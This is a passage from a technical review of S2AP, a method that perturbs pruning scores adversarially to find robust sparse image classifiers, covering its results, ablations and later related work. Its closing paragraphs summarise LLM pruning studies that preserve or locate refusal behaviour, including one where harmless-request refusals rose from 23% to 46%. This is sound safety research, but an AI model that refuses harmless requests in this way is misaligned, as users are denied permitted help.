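S2AP adapts adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method for training robust dense networks. AWP shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the loss at the shifted point, which favours flat regions. S2AP shifts the scores instead:

$$\min_{s}\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;\hat L\big(\theta\odot m(s+z)\big)$$

$\hat L$ is the robust loss averaged over the training images, $z$ is the shift, and $s_l$ and $z_l$ are the parts of $s$ and $z$ that belong to layer $l$. The setting $\gamma$ limits the shift in each layer to a fraction of the length of that layer's score vector. Without this scaling, a shift of the same size could be negligible in one layer and large in another.

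For each batch of images, the search does the following:

1. As in HYDRA, it builds the mask and runs PGD against the pruned network.
2. It takes one gradient step on $z$ that raises the robust loss on the perturbed images.
3. In any layer where $z$ is longer than $\gamma$ times the score vector, it shrinks $z$ to that length.
4. It computes the gradient at the shifted scores $s+z$ and uses it to update the scores.
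5. It removes $z$ from the scores.

Step 5 of the paper's pseudocode subtracts $z$, but no earlier step adds it to the stored scores. The text describes step 5 as undoing the shift, so the mismatch looks like a notation error.

Because the size of the scores does not affect the straight-through gradient, S2AP's update on a batch should match HYDRA's unless S2AP's shift of the scores changes the mask. The shift raises the importance of weights that should increase the loss, those with a positive $g_i\theta_i$, and lowers the importance of useful weights. Near the cut-off, some harmful weights enter the network and some useful ones leave it. S2AP then updates the scores using this worse network, which should push useful weights further above the cut-off.

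The shift is small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ is 0.001, so an evenly spread shift would move each score by a thousandth of the typical score. If the scores in a layer of 2.4 million weights followed a normal distribution and the layer kept 1% of them, such a shift could push only about 70 of the 24,000 kept weights below the cut-off. The actual shift is uneven, so it could affect more.

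### What the stability and sharpness measures capture

Piras and colleagues measured mask stability by counting how many entries of each epoch's mask differed from the first mask (the Hamming distance). On ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, S2AP generally reduced this distance, which dropped suddenly after epoch 5, when the shifts began.

However, this measures how far the mask has moved from its starting point, not how much it fluctuates. A search that never left the magnitude mask it started from would count as perfectly stable but be no better than magnitude pruning. Comparing masks from consecutive epochs would measure fluctuation directly. S2AP's networks were also more robust on VGG-16, even though the original methods were often more stable there, particularly at lower pruning ratios. Stability therefore cannot fully explain S2AP's gain in robustness.

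One of the two sharpness measures is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. A larger value means the loss curves more sharply in the direction where it curves most. S2AP lowered this value in most of the team's plots.

The eigenvalue is harder to interpret than in ordinary training. The true loss is a step function of the scores, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Applying the straight-through rule twice instead gives a matrix with entries $\theta_i H_{ij}\theta_j$, where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the masked weights. This matrix describes how the loss would curve if mask entries could move slightly away from 0 or 1, which they cannot do in a pruned network.

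For the second, more direct measure, Piras and colleagues searched for a small shift in the finished scores that raised the robust loss as much as possible, and recorded the increase. Such shifts can change the mask. At 95% pruning on ResNet-18, with the largest shifts they tried, S2AP reduced the increase from 0.148 to 0.135 for HYDRA and from 0.142 to 0.134 for HARP. At 99%, however, S2AP made HARP's ResNet-18 sharper at four of the five shift sizes while raising its robust accuracy by 0.7 points, so sharpness and robustness were only loosely linked in these experiments.

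### Results on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet

Piras and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned their networks for 100 epochs each with the TRADES loss, using ten-step PGD. The mask search took 20 epochs, and the first five were a warm-up without shifts. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation between runs. The dense network reached 49.4%.

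| Pruning ratio | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 |
| 90% | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 |
| 95% | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 |
| 99% | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 |

HARP's results vary less between runs than HYDRA's. Across the three networks tested on CIFAR-10, the gain exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations in 9 of 12 comparisons for HARP and 2 of 12 for HYDRA.

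S2AP raised robust accuracy in 23 of the 24 CIFAR-10 comparisons, which would be extremely unlikely if it had no effect. The exception was HYDRA on WRN-28-4 at 99% pruning. The size of the gain was much less consistent, and averaged 0.9 points for HARP and 0.6 for HYDRA. Learned layer budgets matter more than S2AP, since the original HARP, which learns them, beat the original HYDRA by 5.3 points on ResNet-18 at 95% pruning.

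On SVHN, S2AP helped in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the WRN-28-4 results are erratic. HYDRA's robust accuracy on that network was 36.3% at 90% pruning, 44.0% at 95% and 31.2% at 99%. S2AP lowered the 95% figure by 5.1 points and raised the 99% figure by 11.2, the largest gain on the dataset. The reported standard deviations are about one point or less, much smaller than the changes between pruning ratios, so large gains on this network are weak evidence for S2AP.

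S2AP improved all eight results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and each gain was larger than the spread between runs. HARP rose from 12.9% to 15.8% at 99% pruning, and HYDRA from 20.1% to 24.2% at 90%. These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because Piras and colleagues report 36.8% robust accuracy for the dense network they took from Zhao and Wressnegger, while the HARP paper reports 28.8%. Piras and colleagues also state a perturbation budget of 8/255 for every test, twice what Sehwag and colleagues used on ImageNet, which should have lowered the accuracy. The S2AP paper does not explain why it is higher.

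S2AP also helped when pruning whole channels. With 15 times fewer arithmetic operations, it improved HYDRA's ResNet-18 from 38.7% to 39.8% and HARP's from 48.3% to 48.6%. In training without attacks, it raised clean accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons, so the benefit is not specific to robust losses.

### The mask or the fine-tuning

S2AP changes fine-tuning as well as the mask search. HYDRA and HARP normally fine-tune with plain adversarial training, but the S2AP versions use AWP on the remaining weights. AWP improves robustness in dense networks, so it could also make the pruned networks more robust even with an unchanged mask.

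Piras and colleagues therefore also measured the pruned networks before fine-tuning. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy S2AP gained over the original method for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Pruning ratio | HYDRA, before fine-tuning | HYDRA, after | HARP, before fine-tuning | HARP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 1.26 | −0.61 | 1.21 |
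| 99% | 1.59 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

At 95% pruning, the masks from S2AP were no better than the originals, and almost all of the gain appeared during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the robust accuracy of the original HYDRA network from 45.6% to 43.0%, but only from 45.6% to 44.2% with S2AP. At 99%, the S2AP masks were better, and fine-tuning slightly reduced their lead. On average over the four ratios, the mask accounts for about three quarters of the gain from adding S2AP to HYDRA on this network, but only about a quarter of the gain from adding it to HARP.

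VGG-16 shows the reverse pattern. At 99% pruning, HARP's mask gave 24.2% robust accuracy before fine-tuning and S2AP's gave 36.4%, but fine-tuning reduced this 12-point lead to 0.7 points. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for a much worse mask. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) also found that three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning brought compressed networks with no prior adversarial training to within about 5% of the robust accuracy of fully adversarially trained ones.

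Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, S2AP's masks were better before fine-tuning in 39 of 48 comparisons, which is good evidence that the search itself helps. But the paper doesn't test the original mask with AWP fine-tuning or the S2AP mask with ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the final gain comes from the mask and how much from AWP fine-tuning.

Shifting the scores during the mask search worked better than shifting the weights in all eight comparisons on ResNet-18, by 1.5 to 2.9 points before fine-tuning. Much of this lead arises because shifting the weights left every network 0.6 to 2.8 points worse than the original search, which uses no shift.

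### Choosing γ, and the cost

The limit $\gamma$ needs tuning for each network and dataset. Piras and colleagues tried six values between 0.00075 and 0.01 at 90% pruning, kept the one with the highest robust accuracy, and used it for all pruning ratios and for fine-tuning. The chosen values range from 0.001 to 0.0075.

The paper does not name a separate set of images for this choice. If the team used the test images, and the published results came from the same runs, the results would be biased in S2AP's favour. The best of six equally good settings typically scores about 1.3 standard deviations above the average one, or about 1.7 points for HYDRA's ResNet-18 at 90%. But this bias should make the gains largest at 90%, where the tuning took place. On CIFAR-10 the gains average 0.7 points at 90%, the same as over all four ratios, so the bias is probably small.

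Using the same $\gamma$ at every pruning ratio may not be ideal. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) argues that pruning shrinks the weight shifts in sharpness-aware training, because fewer weights remain to be shifted, and corrects for this based on the pruning ratio. The argument is about shifts in weights, so it applies more to S2AP's fine-tuning than to its mask search.

S2AP adds one gradient computation per batch to the ten that PGD needs and the one that updates the scores, which should increase the time by about 9%. The mask search for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27, an increase of 21%. The paper reports 17% because it divides by the longer time. Relative to the original methods' times, the increase ranged from 6% to 23% across seven combinations of network and dataset and averaged 14%.

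### Random networks and transformers

Robust scratch tickets keep their random weights and get no fine-tuning, so they isolate S2AP's effect on the mask search. Piras and colleagues found that S2AP improved them in 18 of 24 comparisons, usually by less than a percentage point. Some of the comparisons are uninformative because the VGG-16 tickets reached only 11% to 19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

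The new tickets were also much less robust than those of Fu and colleagues. A ResNet-18 ticket with 5% of its weights reached 34.9% robust accuracy with the original search and 35.4% with S2AP, while Fu and colleagues reported 45.8% under the same attack and budget. A likely reason is that the search ran for 20 epochs instead of 160.

The team also pruned a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. They applied HYDRA to all its linear layers except the last, and left out HARP because its layer quotas do not carry over directly to transformers. S2AP raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 27.9% at 20% pruning, from 25.3% to 26.3% at 40%, and from 24.7% to 25.9% at the highest ratio, which the results table gives as 50% and the text as 60%.

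These figures have no standard deviations and show only that the method runs on transformers. At 50% pruning, the transformer's pruned layers keep about 7 million of their roughly 14 million weights. A ResNet-18 pruned by HYDRA with S2AP to about 112,000 weights reached 37.2%. The transformer probably did worse because it was trained on a small dataset, and transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks.

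*Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) trained binary weight masks on an adversarial loss. It drew the masks from a probability distribution and penalized the number of weights kept, whereas HYDRA ranks scores against a fixed budget. The masked models were more robust than those from earlier pruning methods. Piras and colleagues believe theirs is the first work on pruning transformers for adversarial robustness, but given this earlier paper, that is true at most for images.

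Sparsity alone does not make transformers robust. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had 38.3% robust accuracy without a sparsity penalty and 11.1% with the strongest penalty, which pushes whole neurons towards zero.

### Work after October 2025

Little published research since S2AP trains pruning scores on attacked images. The closest method is C-SAM, from *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026). C-SAM also freezes the pretrained weights and looks for flat regions in the space of masks. Earlier work looked for flatness in the weights. *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (Bair, Yin and colleagues, 2024) aimed to make networks robust to unfamiliar variations in the input, and *Safe* (Lee, Lee and colleagues,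 2025) aimed to improve pruning in general.

C-SAM gives each weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and adds random noise of up to 0.5 to it. One part of the loss penalizes differences between predictions made with two noisy copies of the mask. Another penalizes changes in the prediction when the image changes naturally, such as when a face starts to smile. C-SAM therefore averages over large random shifts, while S2AP uses a small shift chosen to increase the loss.

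The tests also differ, because C-SAM's include no adversarial attack. He and Chen instead certify that a randomly chosen natural change alters the answer with a probability of at most one in a thousand. On photographs of faces, with half the weights removed and the larger of two sets of added training images, they certified 74 of 100 test images for C-SAM and 48 for HYDRA. C-SAM classified 79% of clean images correctly and HYDRA 51%. The certified share was therefore about 94% of clean accuracy for both methods, so C-SAM's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. With the smaller set, C-SAM was also clearly better by this ratio.

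With only 100 test images, a certified accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about four points, so the six-point drop after removing the noise-stability part of the loss is weak evidence that flatness in mask space caused the improvement.

C-SAM also shows that scaled initialization does not suit every mask search. Starting each mask value in proportion to its weight, as HYDRA does, gave 0.49% accuracy, probably because C-SAM, unlike HYDRA, multiplies the weights by the mask values themselves, so mask values near zero shrink most of the weights to almost nothing. C-SAM worked best when the mask values for the largest 30% of weights in each layer started at 1, which gave 74% certified accuracy, compared with 59% for a random start.

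Researchers pruning language models have started to replace the hard cut-off with soft masks, which change gradually. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) compares a soft mask with a straight-through one, both trained on an ordinary loss to keep two of every four weights. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 21.3 with the soft mask and 30.6 with the straight-through mask. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) also trains scores through soft masks with frozen weights, and finds that the units near the cut-off are the most sensitive to score changes. Neither method uses a robust loss, so it remains untested whether soft masks would help HYDRA more than S2AP's shifts do.

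Trained masks can also improve robustness as a side effect. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) trains masks to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar image styles. With 80% of the weights removed, its networks beat the dense ones on two datasets under PGD and a one-step attack at nearly every strength, though neither attack is as strong as AutoAttack.

Most related work on language models concerns harmful requests rather than altered images. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that detects adversarial prompts and, when it finds one, spares the parts of the model that matter for refusal. The paper reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than those of a comparable pruning method that uses the same amount of computation. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, delete weights that are more active in harmful answers than in safe ones, scoring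 them from weight sizes and activations without gradients. Deleting about 3% of the weights of Mistral-7B cut its rate of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%, but the model also refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 23%.

*SafeEvo* (2026) comes closer to HYDRA's technique. It trains masks over a language model with a straight-through estimator and keeps units whose values exceed a threshold. The loss requires the selected units to produce refusals and the rest of the model to comply with harmful requests. The method is meant to locate the units responsible for refusal, not to make the model smaller.
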